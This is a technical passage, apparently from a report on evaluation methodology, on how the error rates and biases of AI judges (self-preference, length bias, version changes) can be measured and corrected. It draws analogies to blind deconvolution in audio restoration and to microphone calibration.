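### Why error rates differ between systems

Other studies also found that a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it marks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models mark one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured specificity only on problems that every system had got wrong at least once, so that easier questions couldn't explain the differences. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much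 stronger Qwen3-32B. Sensitivity varied far less than specificity.

The pattern held for nearly all the judges. Weak systems often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, whereas a strong system may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern with newer models on harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

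This matters because developers usually have labels for old systems and want scores for new ones. Suppose a judge's specificity is 0.68 on the old system and 0.17 on the new one, and its sensitivity is 0.9 on both. If the new system's true accuracy is 0.80, correcting its score with the old system's rates gives 0.98. Old labels can therefore make progress look faster than it is. The biology error went the other way and made the new system look worse than it was, so developers can't assume the error will favour the new system.

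Error rates change again when a model grades its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without saying which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the researchers allowed for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

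Shared blind spots probably explain part of this. When the models answered the questions without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. The bias has exceptions, as it did in the earlier studies of self-preference. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to neutral.

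### A shared correction that worked

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) got good results from a shared correction. They asked 14 models to write comments to help school pupils fix 366 faulty Python programs, then had all 14 judge whether each comment was valid. People checked every comment from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on the five whose comments nobody had annotated before.

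Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so J was only about 0.2. Jain and colleagues fitted all the judges together instead of correcting them one at a time. They applied the pass-rate equation behind the Rogan-Gladen estimator to every pair of system and judge, with g as the system's true share of valid comments. They assumed that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, which is the shared-calibration assumption. The 14 systems and 14 judges gave 196 pass rates, from which they estimated 42 unknowns (14 values of g and 28 error rates). The fit also penalised estimates that departed from the human labels, where these existed.

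With no labels, the maximum error in g was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one system, the method matched the best voting scheme, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did. With labels for five systems, the error fell to 1.2 points.

That last figure is a weaker result than "maximum error" suggests. Only six systems had labels, so each calibration used five and left one to test, and 1.2 is the average of the six single errors. The systems were also very similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their comments valid. Ignoring the judges and guessing the average of the other five systems would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression halved that error, a real but modest gain. Jain and colleagues also chose the weights in the fit by trying many combinations, and this may have made the error look smaller if they used the same six systems.

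Several differences from Fiedler's study could explain why sharing did less harm here:

- **High sensitivity.** Most judges passed nearly all valid comments, which left little room for a gap like the 0.24 in biology.
- **Few invalid comments.** The error formula multiplies a mismatch in specificity by 1 − θ. That was about 0.07 for the comments and 0.23 for Gemma's biology answers, so the same mismatch did less than a third of the damage at equal J.
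- **More labels from more systems.** The five labelled systems supplied roughly 5,000 comments, against 239 answers from one system in biology. Differences between five systems partly average out, which fits the steady fall in error as the researchers added labelled systems.
- **More judges.** Fourteen judges can cancel one another's mismatches, but only if these point in different directions. In biology, the two judges' sensitivity gaps were almost identical (0.24 and 0.23), so averaging them would have achieved nothing.

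The high sensitivity and the narrow range of true scores probably mattered most, and neither is likely on a task where systems often fail. Nobody has shown which difference was decisive, because the two studies differ in all these ways at once.

The studies' goals also require different levels of accuracy. Jain and colleagues estimated each system's score, whereas Fiedler tried to tell two similar systems apart. Four of the six annotated systems had between 92.8% and 93.5% valid comments, so even an error of 1.2 points is too large for ranking them.

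## Can the evaluator's bias be separated from real quality?

An engineer who measures a loudspeaker chooses the sweep, so the loudspeaker's response is the only unknown. A developer with a judge's verdicts but no trusted labels has two unknowns, the quality of the answers and the judge's bias, and observes only their combined effect. Audio engineers face the same difficulty with old recordings when the equipment that coloured them no longer exists.

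### An unknown voice through an unknown horn

The tenor Enrico Caruso (1873–1921) sang into a recording horn whose resonances made some notes much too loud. The horn no longer exists, so Stockham, Cannon and Ingebretsen (1975), in *Blind deconvolution through digital signal processing*, tried to undo such effects from the recordings alone. They gave the name blind deconvolution to the general problem, in which both the signal and the response of the chain it passed through are unknown.

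A recording alone doesn't show how much of the sound came from the voice and how much from the horn. If a recorded note has an amplitude of 6, the voice may have had an amplitude of 3 and the horn a gain of 2, or the voice 6 and the horn 1. *Identifiability and Stability in Blind Deconvolution under Minimal Assumptions* (2015) gives the general rule that multiplying the signal by any nonzero number and dividing the filter by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Using one factor for the whole song would only change the volume of the estimated voice. But if nothing restricts the voice or the horn, the factor can differ at every frequency, and almost any voice fits the recording.

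So the engineer has to assume something about the source. *Deconvolution*, a section of an online textbook on signal processing, describes the simplest assumption for Caruso, that his singing had the same average spectrum as a modern singer's performance of the same music on modern equipment. Dividing the average spectrum of the old recording by that of the modern one then gives the horn's response.

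Suppose the old average is three times the modern one at 800 Hz. The engineer concludes that the horn had a gain of 3 there. But if Caruso's voice was 1.5 times as strong as the modern singer's at that frequency, the horn's gain was only 2, and the filter removes a third of the voice along with the resonance. George Brock-Nannestad objected to this step in *Dynamic-frequency Range* (2006), a mailing-list exchange about old recordings. In his view, the method treats Caruso and Jussi Björling as interchangeable because both were tenors.

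Newer methods still guess at the source, but more accurately. Moliner, Välimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings*, trained a neural network to recognise what kind of sound a recording contains and predict the average spectrum of the undamaged original. In listening tests, the resulting filter did about as well as one computed from the true spectrum. But because the network predicts what is typical of similar recordings, it would tend to dull a performance that really was unusually bright. With the simpler average-spectrum method, loud passages can also dominate the average, according to *A Diffusion-Based Generative Equalizer for Music Restoration* (Moliner, Turunen and colleagues, 2024).

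Weaker assumptions may not be enough to make blind deconvolution solvable. *Fundamental Limits of Blind Deconvolution Part II* (2015) examines sparsity, the assumption that a signal consists mostly of zeros. It concludes that the sparsity found in natural signals is not sufficient, and that the sender has to build extra structure into the signal. An engineer can do that with a test signal but not with a song Caruso has already recorded.

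### Two explanations for the same verdict

AI judges have the same problem, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They start from the model that most people would use to remove a length bias from pairwise choices. If the judge sees answer A first and answer B second, then

probability of choosing A = logistic(θ_A − θ_B + c·(x_A − x_B) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The coefficient c is the bias towards long answers, and κ is the bias towards whichever answer comes first.

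Now add any number δ to the quality of every long answer, and subtract δ from the bias. In symbols, θ becomes θ + δx and c becomes c − δ. The extra terms cancel:

(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B)

Every predicted verdict stays the same. In the following example A is long, B is short and κ is zero.

| Bias towards long answers, c | Quality of A | Quality of B | Chance that the judge chooses A |
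|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
| −1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 62% |

The top row describes a biased judge that usually picks the worse answer, and the middle row describes a fair judge that usually picks the better one. We can't tell them apart from their verdicts, which determine only the apparent quality, θ + cx, up to a constant. Caruso's voice and the horn trade off in the same way when measured in decibels, since adding 6 dB to the voice and subtracting 6 dB from the horn gives the same recording.

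Position bias can be separated from real quality because we can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge chooses whichever answer comes first both times, the answers' quality can't be the reason.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the algebra on real verdicts from four judges, using 48 sets of answers. For each set they tried a range of values for c, refitted the qualities each time, and measured how well the result matched the verdicts in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. A difference of 3 nats means that one value of c makes the observed verdicts about 20 times as probable as another. In all 48 sets the difference was 0.0000 nats, and raising the number of comparisons from 240 to 6,320 did not change it. Every comparison depends on the same apparent qualities, so adding more can only measure those qualities more precisely.

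The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the 48 sets demonstrate it but are not independent evidence for it. Xu and colleagues also say the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician, a specialist in the theory of testing. They criticize people who correct AI judges for reporting the coefficient as if they had measured it.

### Where the reported number comes from

Software that fits this model still returns a value for c because it also uses a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any verdicts. The prior in this study favours qualities and biases near zero. With 30 answers, half of them long, this prior makes c about 0.99 times the gap in average apparent quality between the long and short answers. The correction then leaves the two groups with almost the same average quality.

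In effect, the prior assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, much as the Caruso method assumes that two tenors have the same average spectrum. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which uses no human labels, needs a similar assumption.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on answers built to satisfy its assumption. Each answer gave an overview of the Moon in six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half the answers added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to every statement. Fifteen judges compared the answers in sets of 30, each with five fully correct answers. The table shows the share of those five that the final ranking placed in its top five.

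| Judge | Raw ranking | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12% | 8% |

The correction helped cheap judges whose scores reflected quality but also favoured elaboration. It could not improve the seven judges that were already perfect, and it slightly worsened the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a mild bias towards terse answers. DeepSeek-Coder's scores barely distinguished good answers from bad, so removing its bias left little information for ranking them.

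Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because each of the other three judges with large gains compared just three to five sets. The perfect results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from one set each. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because a bias smaller than the quality gap between the top five and the rest would leave the top five unchanged.

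The choice of covariate also mattered. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated version, but it marked down obvious padding. A correction based on word count would treat elaboration and padding alike.

### When the assumption fails

On real answers, the correction can help or hurt, depending on whether longer answers tend to be better. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs in which people have identified the better answer. In one of the subsets where the worse answer is superficially more attractive, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although it was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the judge and the people favoured longer answers about equally often (55% and 56%), and the correction had almost no effect.

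Xu and colleagues fitted this particular correction to the human verdicts. The gain therefore shows that length and formatting explained many of the judge's mistakes, but it doesn't show that a correction fitted without those verdicts would have found them.

Correcting scores without labels made them less accurate on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores. People tended to score longer summaries higher, and the correction removed that advantage as if it were bias. The share of the best summaries recovered fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the equivalent figure fell from 58% to 52%. That drop is harder to interpret because Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which also ranks detailed answers higher.

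In simulations, the correction helped steadily less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and eventually it did harm. The turning point varied between correlations of 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many answers there were. Developers couldn't use it as a rule even if it were fixed, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the answers' true quality.

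### Judging the same content at two lengths

One remedy is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same θ, so it cancels in the comparison, leaving only c and κ.

Suppose a judge picks the long version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing the first answer are 1.39 when that answer is long and −0.41 when it is short. Half the difference between these values is c (0.90) and half their sum is κ (0.49), so estimating both requires no human labels.

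Xu and colleagues call this a paired rendering design. They analysed the same verdicts twice, first treating the two versions as unrelated answers and then as one piece of content with a single quality.

| Pieces of content | Ordered comparisons | Evidence about c, versions unrelated | Evidence about c, versions paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
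| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Even the smallest set gives strong evidence. The best value of c in the range makes the verdicts about 50,000 times as probable as the worst value does, a difference of 10.8 nats. A prior still affects the estimate, but more data now reduces its influence.

This is the closest a judge's user can get to choosing the test signal. The quality of each answer remains unknown, but the two versions are designed to be equal in quality. The Moon answers certainly were, because the added clauses contained no information. A longer version of a real answer may explain more, and the estimate of c then includes a justified preference. The developer must also pay for the rewriting and the extra comparisons, and the method works only for features that a rewrite can change without affecting quality.

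### Checking against a few trusted labels

The other remedy is to accept the assumption provisionally and test whether the correction helps. A developer collects trusted labels for a few pairs and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the raw ranking does.

Xu and colleagues tested this rule with five judges and 60 sets of answers, drawing the labelled pairs 100 times for each set.

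| Trusted labels | Correction turned on when length was irrelevant to quality | Harmful correction turned on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions |
| 10 | 34% | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 |

The rule rarely does harm, but it often misses a correction that would have helped. With 40 labels, the rankings contained 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% if the correction had always been applied. The zeros don't prove that the rule is safe, because with 60 independent sets, the true rate of harmful decisions could still be as high as 6%.

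Forty labels from a strong AI judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons ($0.014). If a developer reuses the decision for 100 sets of similar answers, the labels add only about 10% to the cost of each set. Using GPT-5.1 for all the judging would cost $0.28 per set and find 93% of the best answers, against 89% for the cheap judge with the correction on, but the correction often stays off after the check. Human labels would cost more than the strong judge's $0.0035 each, but a developer who is willing to trust the strong judge's labels might prefer to let it do all the judging.

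### Separating self-preference from good work

Rewriting an answer can change its length, but it can't easily produce the same answer by another author. For self-preference, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took the missing information from human scores. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness. The same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers fitted

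judge's score = offset + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model)

If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a judge with no offset gives 0.40 to another model's answer that people rate at 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human rating. Because the human score replaces the free quality parameter θ, the extra 0.25 can't be attributed to higher quality.

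GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small.

Errors in the human scores can create an apparent bias of this size. The raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By a standard formula, averaging the scores of three such raters gives a reliability of about 0.54, so only about half the variation in the averages reflects the answers themselves. If a fair judge's own answers are really 0.04 better than the others, the regression attributes only about 0.02 to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference.

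That could explain some of the findings for strong models, and the negative result for Llama 3 8B, whose answers were among the weakest. It is less likely to explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges of other families, the estimates were similar, although those judges may share preferences that people don't have.

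Chae and colleagues used an experiment instead of a reference, changing only whether a list of story elements was labelled as the judge's own or another model's. This resembles paired rendering, because the same list appears under both labels and its quality cancels out of the comparison. Lists scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges favoured lists labelled as their own. Six raised their scores for those lists and lowered them for the others, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

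The effect depends on what the judge is rating. In a follow-up with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score but lowered its feasibility score, so one offset could not correct both. An offset for the label is also useless when the judge isn't told who wrote an answer, as in many evaluations.

In the blind test, Kimi K2.6 rated its own lists 1.09 points above other models' lists, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After adjusting for this agreement and for how harshly each judge scored, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.18 points across the ten judges. It dropped to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost every list one of two adjacent scores. A second analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them also found no clear effect. These analyses use the judges' shared opinion as the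 measure of quality, so they can't detect a preference common to all ten.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

For right-or-wrong verdicts, partial knowledge of a judge's error rates can narrow the range for a system's true accuracy, even without labels. Suppose a judge passes 66% of the system's answers, and we know that its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a true accuracy between 0.52 and 0.68.

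The limits on the evaluator's two error rates are hard to determine. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate them from human labels on the same system's answers. They calculate a range that should contain each error rate with 75% probability, then fit the accuracy and both error rates together, keeping each rate within its range.

Limits that come from the same labels add no outside information, but they act as regularisation, stopping a small sample from producing implausible error rates. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more labels. A version that fitted separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

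If the limits exclude the true error rate, the estimate stays biased no matter how many answers the judge marks. Shen and colleagues prove this for limits that fix each error rate at a single wrong value. When failures are rare, a wrong value for how often the judge fails a good answer does the most damage, because nearly all the answers are good.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Most of these methods treat a human label as the truth. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes such "gold standards" as often biased and almost always noisy. Like AI judges, people differ in severity, and some keep their scores too close to the middle of the scale, which is called centrality.

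*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examines 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for coherence and between 0.47 and 0.50 for the other three. These figures partly reflect how little the scores varied, since most raters gave many 7s. For factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

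To correct for the raters, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

If quality, difficulty and threshold cancel out, a rater with a severity of 0.5 has a 38% chance of giving the higher of the two scores, and a rater with a severity of −0.5 has a 62% chance. The threshold can differ between raters, so the model can also represent centrality.

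The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. In the raw averages, a model called T5 had the highest score of any AI system. After the adjustment, two models that OpenAI trained on human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its ratings from harsh raters, including one who also kept to the middle of the scale.

The new ranking may not be right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the work as a proof of concept, and they fitted the model separately to each system because they could not estimate a version that included all the systems. A Rasch model has no natural zero, because adding 1 to the quality of every summary and to the severity of every rater leaves all the predictions unchanged. Each fit therefore needs its own zero point, and comparing the systems means assuming that these zero points match.

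The same algebra limits the method in general. The method can find that one rater is harsher than another if they score some of the same systems. If one group of people rates only System A and another group rates only System B, it can't tell whether low scores come from a harsh group or a weak system. Even if every rater scores every system, it can't detect a bias that all the raters share.

Raters' severity may also vary from system to system. Their estimated severity did in the summary data, although some of those estimates came from few ratings. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that in the Rasch tradition the data must fit the model, not the other way round, so raters who are harsh only towards certain systems are a reason to doubt the correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that severity can also drift over time.

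Some researchers apply the same model to AI judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and AI raters of summaries. Without a link between the two scales, such results can show which AI judge is harshest but not whether AI judges as a group are harsher than people.

A reference microphone is a more secure standard than a human rater because sound pressure is a physical quantity with a fixed unit, and laboratories can calibrate microphones without already having a calibrated one. They use microphones that also work in reverse as small loudspeakers. A laboratory joins two of them through a cavity of known size and uses electrical measurements to find the product of their sensitivities. Testing each pair among three microphones gives three products, which are enough to work out each sensitivity. If the products are 6, 10 and 15 in some unit,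 the sensitivities must be 2, 3 and 5. Comparing three human raters gives only the differences in their severity, and adding more raters still doesn't show how severe any one of them is in absolute terms.

### Is human preference the right target?

For some purposes, the lack of a physical standard doesn't matter. If a company wants to predict which version of its chatbot users will choose, a representative sample of their votes is a valid reference by definition. A judge that favors long answers exactly as much as the users do then has no bias to correct, which is the view Bridge takes. Many tasks, such as writing a story, also have no answer key that could replace human opinion.

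The case against is that people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to how well it does its job. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which both human and AI evaluators overlooked misinformation and responded to style and signs of authority. A medical answer that patients like can still be wrong. Human raters may also have different needs, so the average of their preferences may not match what any of them wants. Even people who run preference tests sometimes adjust the votes. Chatbot Arena's style adjustment, for example, removes the effect of length from human votes.

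Preference is a reasonable target only when the person choosing can tell whether the answer worked. For code, mathematics or medical facts, a test or an expert's check is a better reference, even if it covers fewer answers.

The choice of target determines how much of a judge's preference the correction removes. Suppose a judge gives long answers a bonus of 0.8 and people give them 0.5. Calibrating on human votes removes 0.3 and leaves 0.5, however many votes are collected. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association nearly disappeared once they controlled for human scores. Either the longer answers were better or people shared the judges' taste for length.

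Paired rendering could also measure people's preferences about length, if they compared short and long versions of the same content, but it would not show whether those preferences are mistaken. A developer could find out more by giving each reader only one version and testing what they understood. If readers of the long version learned more, the extra length had some value, and a correction should keep that part of the bonus.

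## What should be done when the evaluator changes?

An engineer who replaces a microphone has to measure the new one, because the old inverse filter cancels colouring that is no longer there. A correction for an AI judge can also go out of date, for three different reasons:

- A different model takes over the judging, usually because the company behind the judge has released a new version.
- Someone edits the judge's prompt or scoring policy, so the same model marks more strictly or more leniently.
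- The judge and its prompt stay the same, but it starts to receive a different kind of material, on which it makes different errors.

Any of these can raise or lower a system's scores when the system itself hasn't changed.

### What pinning a version prevents

The usual precaution is to pin the judge, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the company can point to a different model. For example, OpenAI's general name chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on October 7, 2026. A judge that used this name would have changed that day without any edit to the developer's code.

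Pinning prevents such surprises, but pinned versions don't last. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model on its shutdown date. The GPT-5 version dated August 7, 2025, will shut down on December 11, 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, so a judge pinned to it lasts about sixteen months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public Claude model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can download their parameters and keep a copy.

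A pinned judge can also give different results on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the comparisons in Arena-Hard, a test built from 500 user prompts. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% of those in AlpacaEval. Ayyagari suspects the cause is the way cloud services process requests in batches, but did not test this.

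Most of this is random error, which averages out over a whole test. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same five of the ten systems made the top five in every run. Switching to a new version of a judge had a larger effect. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of systems in opposite orders, while two runs of the same version differed on about 2.

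Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. The notice period before a shutdown is the last chance to run the old and new versions on the same answers.

### What a new version can change

A newer or larger judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of answers with known verdicts. The only clear improvement came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, and only on two of the four sets. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference.

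Equal accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable, though. Suppose one has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and its replacement has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. Both are right 80% of the time on a test where half the answers are correct. But if a system gets 80% of its answers right, the first judge passes 78% of all its answers and the second only 58%.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied replacement for graded scores. They describe a judge's score as

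score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of the item on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The offset b shifts the total, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these, and the remedy depends on which one changed.

| What changes | Effect on the scores | Remedy |
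|---|---|---|
| Origin (b) | Scores shift, but items keep their order | Calibrate the old scores to the new scale |
| Order (the weights w) | Some items swap places | Rescore the old items with the new judge |
| Resolution (g becomes nearly flat) | Many items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

To calibrate, a developer has both versions score the same sample and fits a curve that converts old scores to the new scale. This makes results from before and after the switch comparable, but finding out which version is closer to the truth still requires trusted labels.

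Calibration fails when the new evaluator ranks items in a different order, because one old score can correspond to several new ones. Suppose one research proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 5 and 7. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both a 6. If the new version puts three quarters of the weight on soundness, the proposals get 7 and 5.5, and no formula can convert the old score of 6 into both numbers. Zhang and Yang prove that, for a sufficiently varied set of items, a rising curve can convert every old score to the new one only if the weights keep the same proportions.

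These weights are not visible from outside, so a developer can identify the kind of change only from its effect on the scores.

### Three replacements

To see which kinds of change occur in practice, Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models as judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They kept fixed copies of all six so that only the version could change. The models scored up to 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions and identified their flaws. The anchor set contained 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. Zhang and Yang set their main analyses in advance.

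The table gives the shift in average score, measured in standard deviations. The wider pool contains 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Gap between sound and flawed anchors | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 higher | 0.33 higher | 1.88 to 3.17 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 lower | 0.11 lower | 1.00 to 3.92 | 26% |
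| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 higher | 0.45 higher | 0.73 to 0.24 | 86% |

Two of these three newer judges were more lenient, although many developers expect newer judges to be stricter. Gemma was clearly stricter only on the anchors, and its shift on the wider pool could be due to chance.

Qwen mostly changed its origin. The new version gave higher average scores to weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

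The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently from the old one. It scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher. These differences nearly cancel in the average, so adding a constant to every score would fix almost nothing. The new ranking was also better. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Keeping the old version for consistency would therefore have meant keeping a worse judge.

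The new version of Mistral lost resolution, giving 93% of the wider pool the same score. A dashboard that tracked just the average would have shown only a more lenient judge. The model could still tell good proposals from bad ones to some extent, but it failed to turn that assessment into a number. It wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list flaws, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones.

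Changing the temperature did not restore Mistral's scores, but rewording the prompt helped. It reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from 90% to 65%, although the scores remained much less spread out than the old version's. The same model worked normally on 48 pieces of code, where the most common score made up only 31% of scores and the score gap between correct and faulty code barely changed. A judge that fails on one task or prompt may therefore work on another, so a developer has to check each use separately.

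Zhang and Yang also tested whether a difference in subject knowledge explained the gap between versions. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, which could be chance. Lists of general facts with no information about the proposal narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17, so the small effect probably came from the format.

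### What calibration could repair

For Qwen, a straight line from old scores to new ones typically removed 76% to 81% of the average shift when fitted to 40 to 80 proposals drawn at random from the wider pool. A line fitted to 24 anchors did worse than no correction, because the anchors were not typical of the pool. The anchors were even less suitable for Gemma, because the old version had scored them all between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to determine the slope.

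The line did little to correct scores for individual proposals. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted it to the whole pool, it reduced the spread of the differences between versions by less than 8% for both Qwen and Gemma. When both Qwen versions scored the pool again, the differences for individual proposals had a correlation of only 0.25 with the first set, so most of the spread was random error that no correction could have removed. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the line did not capture real changes.

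When a pipeline keeps the top 30% of proposals, a new evaluator version that ranks them differently can change which ones are kept. Switching versions replaced 37% of the chosen set for Qwen and 39% for Gemma. Some of this would have happened anyway, since two runs of the same Qwen version also chose sets that differed by 24% to 29%. In a later analysis that subtracted this noise, the new version accounted for about 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, although Gemma's total was about 52% instead of 39%. The figure for Mistral was 59% in the first analysis and about 34% in the later one. Mistral's top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties, because so many of its scores are tied.

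### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which both versions score the anchor set before the new one is put to use. The developer then asks three questions in this order:

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? If more than half of its scores are the same, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations, don't use it.
2. Has the order changed? Compare the two versions' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If τ is lower than each version's τ with its own repeat run, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
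3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions disagree about whether more than 10% of the anchors reach the pass mark, calibrate.

About 24 anchors were enough for the judges that worked, provided the anchors included both sound and flawed items. Checking the share of identical scores is also essential, because the gap alone can miss a problem. Mistral's gap of 0.24 was so close to the threshold that it triggered the alarm only 51% of the time when the researchers resampled the anchors.

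Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their results, so their comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which they did not use to choose the thresholds, is a better test. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and the gap between sound and flawed proposals stayed large (3.52 with GPT-5.4 and 3.11 with GPT-5.5). The two models disagreed on whether 12.5% of the anchors met the pass mark of 6, so the researchers concluded that calibration was needed.

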